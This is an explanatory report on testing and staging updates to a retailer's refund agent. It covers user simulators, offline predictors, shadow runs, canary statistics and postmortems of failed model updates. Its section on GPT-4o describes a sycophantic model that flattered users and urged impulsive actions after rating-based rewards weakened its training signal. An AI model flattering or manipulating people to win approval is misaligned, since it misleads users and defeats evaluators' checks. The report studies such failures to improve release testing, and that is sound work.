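The refund agent's customers also react to it. If the candidate asks a question the incumbent never asked, the recording contains no reply, so a language model has to play the customer too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that the messages an agent receives depend on both the agent and the user. The same agent may therefore have different conversations with simulated customers than with real ones.

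*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely simulated users resemble people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, which normally gives that role to a language model, and 31 simulators faced the same agent. Each simulator's score out of 100 averaged six measures of its similarity to people: its style, how it gave information, how it sought clarification, how it reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with it, and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

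Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start. They were more cooperative than people, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates.

Using a stronger model did not reliably make the simulated customer more realistic. Training a model on real users' messages may help. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which assistants performed substantially worse with such models than with overly cooperative simulators. But in Zhou and colleagues' test, the four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

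The gap in task success between simulated and human customers was smaller than the overall scores suggest. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences in the agent's success rate between the two kinds of customer. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. The human customers were paid participants playing a role, and they may well have been more patient than real customers waiting for their own money.

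The choice of simulator can still change the result more than a typical update would. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the customer. That difference is nearly three times the 3-point margin in the refund agent's non-inferiority test.

The retailer should therefore test both versions with the same simulated customers, though the simulator's errors may still favour one of them. If simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, a new version that no longer asks for missing order numbers will look as good as the current one until real customers use it.

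### Nubank's simulated and real conversations

In *Screen Before You Serve* (September 2026, revised by November), the bank Nubank compared simulated conversations with real ones for a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries in Brazil. A simulator called SnowGlobe played the customers, intercepted the agent's tool calls and returned invented results.

The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four agent versions that Nubank had already deployed. GPT-4.1 mini checked every conversation for five kinds of failure, and each version's score was the average of the five failure rates. The researchers also tried a plain simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customers and the tools with much less planning.

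| Version | Real conversations | SnowGlobe | Plain simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

SnowGlobe's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, but with only four versions this is weak evidence. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur about a quarter of the time. SnowGlobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would do at least as well one time in six.

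Deciding whether to release an update requires knowing whether it makes the agent better or worse, and by how much. SnowGlobe correctly predicted the direction of change at all three steps from version 1 to version 4, which would happen by chance one time in eight. It was much less accurate about the size of the change. It put version 2's failure rate 22.5 points above version 1's, when the real difference was 2.9 points. The plain simulator did worse, with a correlation of −0.09, and ranked version 4 last although it was the best in real use.

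SnowGlobe's customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. When Nubank's experts read 100 conversations without seeing the tool calls, they correctly identified 77 as real or simulated.

Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor, Card Management, which handles a wider range of requests. Its fifth version made unnecessary transfers to staff in 16.0% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first. In an A/B test with real customers, Card Management raised the share of sessions completed without staff by 4.9 percentage points over the old agent, and its customer satisfaction score was 36.7 points higher on a scale from −100 to 100.

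For a second update, Nubank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B to replace the agent's model. In these simulations, the new model failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model, and the team reduced these failures by changing the prompt. In the live test, the new model raised the share of sessions completed without staff by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

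These gains suggest that simulation helped Nubank find faults and improve its agents, but they don't show how well it predicts live results. The simulation compared two versions of Card Management, while the first live test compared Card Management with the old delivery agent. In the second case, Nubank reports a live test of only the chosen configuration, so the rejected ones might have done just as well. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes SnowGlobe.

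Nubank's simulation also doesn't test the real systems behind the tools. A similar simulation for the refund agent could miss that the agent sends the same refund twice when the payment service responds too slowly.

### Offline scores and live experiments

Studies with more updates give a better idea of how well offline scores, which need no live traffic, predict live results. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied a conversational assistant that uses tools. They had each candidate reply to 4,832 fixed conversations, and a classifier scored the replies by how likely a user was to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then turned the difference between the candidate's and incumbent's scores into a forecast of user engagement.

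They then froze the formula and tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later live experiments. It forecast a clear change in 75 of them. The live results significantly confirmed 58 of those forecasts and significantly contradicted none. Those 58 were most of the 68 significant changes in the live tests. Without the formula, the classifier's raw score was right 24 times and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times.

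Much of the improvement came from adding to the formula whether the candidate's model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the incumbent's. All 31 wrong-direction forecasts came from comparisons between different tiers. Within the same tier, the formula was right in 25 of 42 forecasts and the raw score in 23 of 40, so the formula had no clear advantage. A change to the refund agent's prompt that kept the same model would be a same-tier comparison, which is harder to forecast.

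Li and colleagues also tested whether simulating more of the conversation helped. They used F1, which combines the share of forecasts that were right with the share of real changes that were forecast. On one set of experiments, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but eight turns gave only 76.2%. On a larger set, three turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Engagement is also a poor measure of safety, since a customer whose refund went to the wrong account may well return within six hours.

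Meta's method depends on a record of past updates with both offline and live results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that even an accurate grader cannot replace that record, because it may judge every reply correctly while measuring something that has no effect on the live outcome. The team needs to know whether updates that scored better offline also did better in use.

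In the simplest version of Schultzberg's model, offline and live effects follow a joint normal distribution across updates. Let a and b be their average sizes, V and U their variances, and C their covariance. Let e² be the variance of the error in measuring the offline effect. After an offline improvement of x, the expected live effect is:

b + [C / (V + e²)] × (x − a)

The variance around that expectation is:

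U − C² / (V + e²)

The team can use these two numbers to calculate the chance that the update has no benefit or does harm. The team ships the update without a live test only if that chance is below a limit such as 10%. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support agent, true offline effects explain 60% of the variation in true live effects. Even so, an update would need an offline improvement of at least 2.9 percentage points to ship without a live test. About four in five updates would need a live test before the team could decide whether to ship or drop them.

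When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline tests from the media site Upworthy, offline scores explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, and the rule sent every headline to a live test. Unsurprisingly, the scores predicted clicks poorly, because the offline grader had rated how informative the headlines were, not how tempting. A retailer could make a similar mistake by grading an agent's politeness to predict how many claims it will resolve.

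A team that releases updates on offline scores alone also stops collecting evidence that those scores still predict live results. Schultzberg recommends running a live test on a random share of the updates that would otherwise skip it.

Predicting live results from simulated customers has also had little success in marketing. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulated 67 past tests on a large shopping service, each with 1,000 simulated customers modelled on real participants. The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, but always predicting a positive effect would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were also so small that two runs of the same live test would agree on direction only 69% of the time.

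The simulated and real tests each classified a change as worth launching, harmful or inconclusive. Their classifications matched in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for guessing. The simulation also overestimated the size of the effects, as SnowGlobe did for version 2 of Nubank's agent. The study tested advertisements, not agent updates, but a release test with simulated customers could have the same problem.

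*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a closer relationship, with a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's overall scores and live results. However, the model scored proposed strategies for live experiments, not an agent's conversations with customers.

### Checking the simulator on rare harms

These comparisons cover common outcomes, such as Nubank's failure rates of 30% to 44%. They do not show that a simulator can predict wrong payments that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and Nubank's 250 simulated conversations per version would be far too few to estimate a rate that low.

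The retailer can check its simulator by running the incumbent in it and comparing the results with the incumbent's live record of 20 wrong payments in a million sessions. But even a perfect simulator would produce only about four wrong payments in 200,000 runs, which would cost $100,000. That is too few to distinguish a good simulator from one that halves the rate.

Checking the simulation against a more common mistake that can lead to a wrong payment would cost less. If the current version opens the wrong customer's record in 1 of every 500 live sessions, 10,000 realistic simulated runs, which cost $5,000, should include about 20 such mistakes. If there are only five, the simulation is probably too easy, perhaps because its customers never share a surname or always give the right order number.

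## Canary releases and staged rollouts

Even a good simulator leaves out whatever its builders did not know about their customers and tools, so some of the evidence about a candidate has to come from live sessions. In a staged rollout, an organisation collects that evidence while limiting how many people a fault can reach. A typical sequence is:

1. Shadow runs: the candidate receives copies of live sessions and proposes actions, but only the incumbent acts.
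2. Internal use: staff use the candidate before customers do.
3. A canary: the candidate serves a small share of live traffic, such as 1%, and the incumbent serves the rest.
4. Larger shares: the candidate's share grows in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and 100%.

Before the rollout begins, the organisation should set a minimum duration, a condition for advancing and a trigger for rollback for each stage. The minimum duration should cover weekdays and weekends and give customers time to report problems. If a stage ends with neither the condition nor the trigger met, usually because it had too few sessions, the candidate should keep its current share of traffic.

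Internal use mainly catches obvious faults, such as a tool that no longer works. If the retailer's staff make 500 refund requests, a candidate that misdirects refunds at ten times the limit still has a 61% chance of misdirecting none of them.

### Shadow runs

A shadow run has an advantage over replaying old records because the candidate receives each session as it happens, when the order database is in the right state. The retailer can even let the candidate look up orders itself, while a program between the candidate and its tools records any proposed refunds without sending them.

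As with a recording, comparing the two agents in a shadow run stops being meaningful once the candidate diverges from the incumbent, because the customer replies only to the incumbent. If a language model generates the missing replies, the shadow run becomes a simulation.

If the two versions choose the same next step 90% of the time, they are still on the same path after 8 steps in 43% of sessions, and after 20 steps in only 12%. The sessions that stay on the same path are probably the easiest ones, so a failure rate based on them would be too low. Shadow runs are most useful to the retailer at the first step where the versions differ, because both were responding to the same situation. A person can judge which step was better, and even one proposed refund to a different account is worth reviewing.

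Shadow runs are not free, since each costs as much as a test run. Shadowing a full month of refund sessions would cost $100,000.

Shadow runs can also disturb the live service. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to its recommendation system by replaying recorded requests, with some calls reaching live services. In one case, the replays repeatedly triggered a hidden fault that made a shared service's workers crash and restart. In another, a changed version sent malformed data that left workers unable to serve anyone until Meta restarted them. Meta now sends replays to separate copies of the shared services where it can. Over 90 days, workers in those copies stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the ones that served users. For the refund agent, shadowing every session would roughly double the number of order lookups,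 which could slow the incumbent.

### Control groups

The retailer compares the canary with a control group over the same period. It assigns customers at random to the candidate or the incumbent, so outside events such as a sale or a postal strike affect both groups alike. A comparison with last month's results would mix the effects of those events with the effect of the update.

The comparison can still go wrong if the candidate's share of traffic changes. Suppose 5% of sessions fail in a quiet week and 15% in a sale week, whichever version handles them. The candidate serves 1% of traffic in the quiet week and 50% in the sale week, and the incumbent serves the rest. Over both weeks, the candidate fails 14.8% of the time and the incumbent only 8.4%, although they are equally good. This is Simpson's paradox. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao,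 Liu and Deb, 2019) explains that Uber avoids it by keeping the two groups the same size at every stage. When 5% of users have the new feature, another 5% form the control group, and Uber leaves the other 90% out of the analysis.

The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each session, to one version of the agent. A customer whose request fails will often try again, and if the second attempt goes to the other version, the first version's mistake affects the second version's results. *From traces to experiments*, a guide by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva from the monitoring company Datadog, also advises teams to keep each assignment fixed.

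The analysis must also allow for customers who return, because one person's sessions tend to go well or badly together. Zhao and colleagues randomly split a week of Uber's data into two groups with no real difference and tested for a difference every hour. A sequential test that treated sessions as independent raised too many false alarms. Three versions that corrected for this kept the false-alarm rate below 5%. Uber chose the version that requires the least stored data. This version randomly divides users into ten sets, recalculates the average without each set in turn, and estimates the margin of error from how much the ten results differ.

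Adjusting for data from before the test can shorten a canary. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes a streaming service's canary that assigned devices at random. Adjusting for each device's earlier performance gave a clear result sooner. The retailer could adjust for whether a customer had disputed a refund before.

### Checking the canary continuously

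Developers at Netflix repeatedly checked unfinished canaries using tests designed for a fixed sample size, so Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian replaced those tests with confidence sequences (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, 2022).

Their test compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the delay before a video starts, because an average can hide serious harm to a few users. An agent's average cost could likewise stay the same while a few sessions run for hundreds of steps. The test rejects the new version when the ranges for the two groups no longer overlap at some point in the distribution, and accepts it when any remaining difference is, with high confidence, below a tolerance set in advance.

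In one canary, the test took 65 seconds to detect longer delays. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

The refund agent can't match that speed, because a 1% canary handles only about 67 sessions a day. After a month, with 2,000 sessions in each group, the Netflix formula would detect a change in the distribution of costs only if the share of sessions below some cost differed by at least about 13 percentage points between the groups. Lindon and colleagues also found that their method takes longer when events are rare, such as video starts on an uncommon device.

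For counts of failures, Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, offer a test that needs to know only which group each new failure comes from. Let ρ be the canary's share of the sessions being compared. If the versions are equally good, each failure has a probability ρ of coming from the canary, however busy the day is. After x failures in the canary and y in the control group, the retailer calculates:

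odds = [x! × y! ÷ (x + y + 1)!] ÷ [ρˣ × (1 − ρ)ʸ]

The first bracket is the probability of that sequence of failures, averaged over all possible values of the canary's true share of failures from 0 to 1. The second is the sequence's probability if the versions are equally good. The odds start at 1, and if the versions are equally good, each new failure leaves the odds unchanged on average. The chance that they ever reach 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the retailer can check after every failure, stop when the odds reach 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

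Suppose the canary gets 1% of traffic and the control group gets the other 99%. The incumbent makes about four wrong refunds a month. After those four, one wrong refund in the canary gives odds of 3.5, and a second raises them to 99, so the retailer rolls back. If the control group were as small as the canary, it would probably have no wrong refunds, and the odds would not reach 20 until the canary had made eight. A candidate at ten times the limit would take about four months to make that many.

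A large control group is therefore much better for rare harms. To avoid Simpson's paradox, the retailer can start a new test whenever the canary's share changes, dividing the 5% among the stages. With three stages, the odds would have to reach 60, and two wrong refunds are still enough for that in this example.

Ordinary failures are common enough for equal groups to work. If the candidate succeeds 87% of the time and the incumbent 90%, the odds reach 20 after about 3,100 sessions in each group, compared with 1,400 for the fixed-size test. Collecting 3,100 sessions per group takes more than six weeks at a 1% share but less than five days at 10%. When a team expects small changes, Lindon and Malek suggest shortening the wait by giving more weight to small differences in the first bracket.

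### The refund agent's rollout

The retailer also needs to compare the candidate with its fixed limit on wrong refunds. The table shows what the retailer would see in a month at each share.

| Candidate's share | Sessions a month | Chance of any wrong refund, at the limit | Chance at ten times the limit | Average wait for the first, at ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 18% | 86% | 15 days |
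| 10% | 20,000 | 86% | over 99% | 36 hours |
| 50% | 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 7 hours |
| 100% | 200,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 4 hours |

A month at 1% of traffic without a failure is weak evidence of safety, because its 2,000 sessions support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 15 in 10,000, which is fifteen times the limit. The canary can check the results of the 30,000 test runs but can't replace them.

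Rolling back at the first wrong refund would also be a mistake at larger traffic shares, because a candidate exactly at the limit would almost certainly make one. The number of wrong refunds that triggers a rollback has to rise with the number of sessions. In the plan below, each trigger has about a 2% chance of rolling back a candidate at the limit. The other percentages are the chances of rolling back a worse candidate that reaches that stage.

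| Share | Duration | Sessions | Roll back at | Three times the limit | Ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 2,000 | 2 wrong refunds | 12% | 59% |
| 10% | 15 days | 10,000 | 4 wrong refunds | 35% | 99% |
| 50% | 6 days | 20,000 | 6 wrong refunds | 55% | over 99% |
| 100% | first 30 days | 200,000 | 30 wrong refunds | over 99% | over 99% |

The retailer can watch these counts continuously without adding false alarms, because a count can only rise. Over all four stages, the plan rolls back a candidate at the limit about 7% of the time and one as safe as the incumbent about 0.1% of the time. By the end of the 50% stage, the candidate has handled 32,000 live sessions, enough to support the claim that it is within the limit if none led to a wrong refund.

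If the retailer learns of every wrong refund immediately, a candidate with ten times the allowed rate of wrong refunds makes about 3 on average before rollback. The average is about 13 at three times the limit and about 24 at twice the limit, because a candidate at twice the limit has a 63% chance of reaching full traffic. If the retailer released the candidate to everyone at once and kept only the last rollback trigger, the average would be about 30 in each case. The stages therefore protect customers much better from a very bad candidate than from a slightly bad one.

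Part of that saving comes from the stricter early triggers, which the retailer could also apply to the first few hours of a full release. Limiting the candidate to a small share of traffic helps most when people take time to notice the harm. Suppose customers report a wrong refund a week after it is paid. In the week before they report the refund that should trigger a rollback, a candidate making wrong refunds at ten times the limit would make another 47 at full traffic, about 5 at a 10% share, and fewer than one at 1%.

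With that delay, the six-day stage at 50% would end before the first report arrived. The retailer would have to wait another week before expanding, or find the mistakes sooner. A program that compares each day's refunds with the accounts used to pay for the orders could cut the delay to a day.

### How fast to expand

Zhao and colleagues at Uber compared three rules for increasing the candidate's share. The time-based rule spends a day at each stage. The power-based rule sets the next share so that the test will have enough users to detect a regression of a stated size. The risk-based rule increases the share as fast as possible while keeping the probability that total loss exceeds a chosen limit below 10%.

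Each rule was tested 200 times on real data with no regression, and 200 times after the measured outcome was artificially shifted by about 5%. The time-based rule was tested on two timetables, both with a final stage of 50% before full release.

| Rule | Average time to detect the shift | Average time to full release without it | Trials with the shift that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
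| Time-based: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12% |
| Time-based: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest in both situations and kept losses as low as the slower timetable did. Going from 5% to 10% at the second stage of the timetable nearly doubled the share of trials with excessive losses, an increase that chance would not easily explain. Even so, the Uber researchers recommend starting with a timetable because it is easy to set up and developers can see what comes next.

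These experiments used an outcome that occurred in about 70% of sessions, so the results apply better to the refund agent's success rate than to its wrong payments. At a 1% share, a power-based or risk-based rule would have almost no data on wrong payments, so its choice would depend mainly on the assumptions the retailer had entered.

### Harm that a rollback does not undo

Rollback stops the candidate from acting again but leaves its past actions in place. In the blog post *The Rollback Is the Product*, software developer paddo (2026) points out that a team cannot undo a sent email or a payment. It can only make a correction, and it must write the code for that in advance. The retailer could reduce the problem by holding the candidate's refunds for 24 hours, so that it can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves.

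A candidate that receives only 1% of traffic can still harm every customer. If it has permission to delete the order database, it can destroy all customer records in one session. Monitoring would detect the deletion too late. As Nadgowda and colleagues explain, monitors limit how long a fault lasts but can't prevent an immediate failure, so the service that receives a harmful request has to refuse it.

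Rolling back to the incumbent also leaves the candidate's changes to the data in place. A faulty candidate may have written wrong notes in customer records, and the incumbent will read them after the rollback. Some sessions will be half finished, with customers waiting for refunds that the incumbent has no record of. If the candidate has changed the format of its records, the incumbent may be unable to read them. The retailer should therefore label every note, message and payment with the version that produced it, and practise repairing the data as well as switching versions.

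Some harms are never reported. A customer who is owed $10 may not ask for it, and a person who received it by mistake has little reason to say so. If customers report only one wrong refund in five, a candidate whose rate of wrong refunds is ten times the limit will appear to be at twice the limit. Its chance of passing the first three stages then rises from almost nothing to 63%.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities may still cause trouble when Uber releases it everywhere. Random assignment prevents this during the test, but not afterwards. A canary in October provides little evidence about gift returns in January, and one that excludes expensive orders for safety provides no evidence about them.

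Finally, agents can affect one another and the people who work with them. If the candidate hands 15% of sessions to staff instead of 10%, it might add 100 cases a month with 1% of traffic, which the staff can absorb. With all the traffic, it would add 10,000, and customers would wait for days. Comparison with the control group may not reveal such problems, because both versions use the same staff and database. If the candidate's extra cases also delay the incumbent's customers, results get worse in both groups and the difference between them stays small.

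### How organisations release agents today

Most published guidance explains how to run a canary release for an agent but gives no measurements of how well the method works. Microsoft's *Implement progressive deployment strategies*, a training page, recommends giving a new agent 5% of traffic for 24 hours and then 25%, 50% and 100% over several days. Every four hours, an automatic check runs the new version on a test set, and the system rolls it back if its scores are more than 5% below the current version's. Quality needs checking as well as speed and errors because, as Microsoft points out, a new prompt can completely change an agent's behaviour without changing either.

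For the refund agent, 5% of traffic for 24 hours is about 333 sessions. A candidate at ten times the wrong-refund limit would have only a 28% chance of sending a wrong refund in that time. The automatic check would not count a wrong refund anyway, because it scores the test set, not the live sessions. The check also doesn't allow for chance. With a test set of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between repeated runs, an unchanged agent with a 90% success rate would have about a one-in-six chance of failing at least one of the first six checks.

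The page's sample code also increases the candidate's share of traffic faster than the page recommends. It adds 20 percentage points after each successful check, so a team that copied it would reach full traffic within a day.

Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, can split traffic between versions by percentage, and Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents* gives a 90/10 split as an example of a canary. According to Microsoft's documentation, Foundry by default serves a new version as soon as someone creates it, unless the team has pinned traffic to another version. A team could therefore release a candidate to everyone just by creating it for a test. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, from October 2026, tells teams to pin the current version first and to promote only the exact version they tested. In the rollouts behind that advice, traffic splitting "could wait".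 In a November 2026 guide, Microsoft makes each application team responsible for routing sessions to the canary.

Datadog's guide gives better statistical advice. Virani and colleagues tell teams to choose the success measure, guardrails and stopping rule before the experiment, and not to stop early because the main result looks good. They consider a small wording change safe enough to release after offline tests and a light check in production, but recommend a staged rollout for a model change. The guide's figures are illustrative and do not come from experiments. Datadog also sells tools for this, and InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the company has added live comparisons of agent versions to its monitoring platform.

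After problems with its coding agent, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to add "soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts" for any change that might make the model less capable, according to paddo. During a soak period, a team watches a new version before expanding its use. The promise does not specify rollout shares, durations or triggers.

Rollout timetables for ordinary software vary widely. According to paddo, Vercel, which hosts websites, releases updates to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage, while Amazon takes most of a week to reach all its regions. Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments. Stripe has not said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, so the figure does not show how accurate its checks are.

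The best measurements of canary releases still come from Netflix and Uber, and they cover conventional software with far more traffic than most agents have. Nubank and Meta have measured how agent updates affect live customers, but not how quickly a canary detects a harmful update. A retailer can test its own rollout by releasing a deliberately worsened agent. For example, it could give 1% of customers a version that asks one needless question and measure how long its monitoring takes to send an alert.

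## Updates that passed their tests and failed in use

In their accounts of failed updates from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described eight faults that their tests had not stopped. The seven with published dates lasted between four days and about six weeks before being removed.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

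OpenAI's review before release had four main parts:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help. They could block a release, but tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.
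- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training rewards. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to earn them in a test too, even if its replies are no better. OpenAI believes that the added ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

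A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund agent. If a candidate starts paying claims that the refund policy excludes, customers will probably rate it more highly, and comparing more sessions will make the retailer more confident that the worse agent is better.

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' doubts outweighed the good results. It released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. But OpenAI does not say how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers think every new version feels slightly off, their doubts are weak evidence against any particular version.

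A team can also turn a vague doubt into a test. If the retailer's staff feel that the candidate is too agreeable, they can give both versions 500 claims that the policy excludes and count how many each version pays. The test would cost $500 in total.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The sycophantic version was therefore in use for up to five days. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 10% of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have received it, though OpenAI might have taken longer to notice complaints from a smaller group.

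After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality issues, even if the A/B results look good and the problem can't be measured precisely. This gives expert testers more influence, but OpenAI has not said how many of them must object, or how strongly, to stop a release.

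### Faults in the service behind Claude

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
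- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies, and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Anthropic removed the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

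Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Its engineers also did spot checks and deployed to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

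A fault like the routing error barely changes an overall score. Suppose 0.8% of the refund agent's sessions go to the wrong servers, where they fail 20% of the time instead of 10%. Overall success then falls from 90% to 89.92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the retailer would need about 1.7 million sessions from before the fault and as many from after it began. If it knew which servers had handled each session, it could compare the two groups with about 155 sessions from each, and the wrong servers would handle that many in three days.

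Customers of a commercial model usually can't see which server answered them, so they depend on the provider to make this comparison. A canary wouldn't help the retailer either, because the candidate and the incumbent use the same service and would get worse together. The retailer also might not be testing an update at the time. It could run 100 fixed tasks every day for $1,500 a month, but on average fewer than one a day would reach the wrong servers, so the tasks would reveal a total breakdown but not a fault of this size.

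Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. This should help detect routing errors, which a test that bypasses the normal routing can't catch. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a check needs far fewer runs than a comparison of success rates, because a model that works properly almost never writes Thai in an English conversation, so even a few cases are strong evidence of a fault.

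The compiler fault was harder to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. A workaround Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed their new code had fixed the underlying cause. Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairing software can make it worse. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

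InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. He also objected that Anthropic's remedies relied on more evaluations. A unit test that compared the approximate method with an exact one could have checked for this fault much more directly than a test of Claude's answers. But it might still have passed, because the fault also depended on what else the chip was doing.

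Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but at first the company could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. In its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it identify and isolate the faults.

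The reports were confusing partly because the harm was uneven. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September but did not finish on Amazon's platform until 18 September, just over six weeks after the error first appeared.

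### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes to Claude Code that made it worse for many users. They affected the product built around the models, so they resemble changes a retailer might make to its own agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how each change got through testing.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept that loss of intelligence. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April.

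The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

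The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. But the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One was running only inside Anthropic, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

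More runs of an ordinary test would not have revealed this bug. If each of the refund agent's test runs takes three minutes, even 30,000 runs will include no customer who leaves for an hour to look for a receipt. The retailer could create such sessions by moving the test system's clock forward between messages, but first it has to realise that they are missing from its tests. It can find such omissions by comparing simple features of its test runs and live sessions, such as the longest pause and the number of messages.

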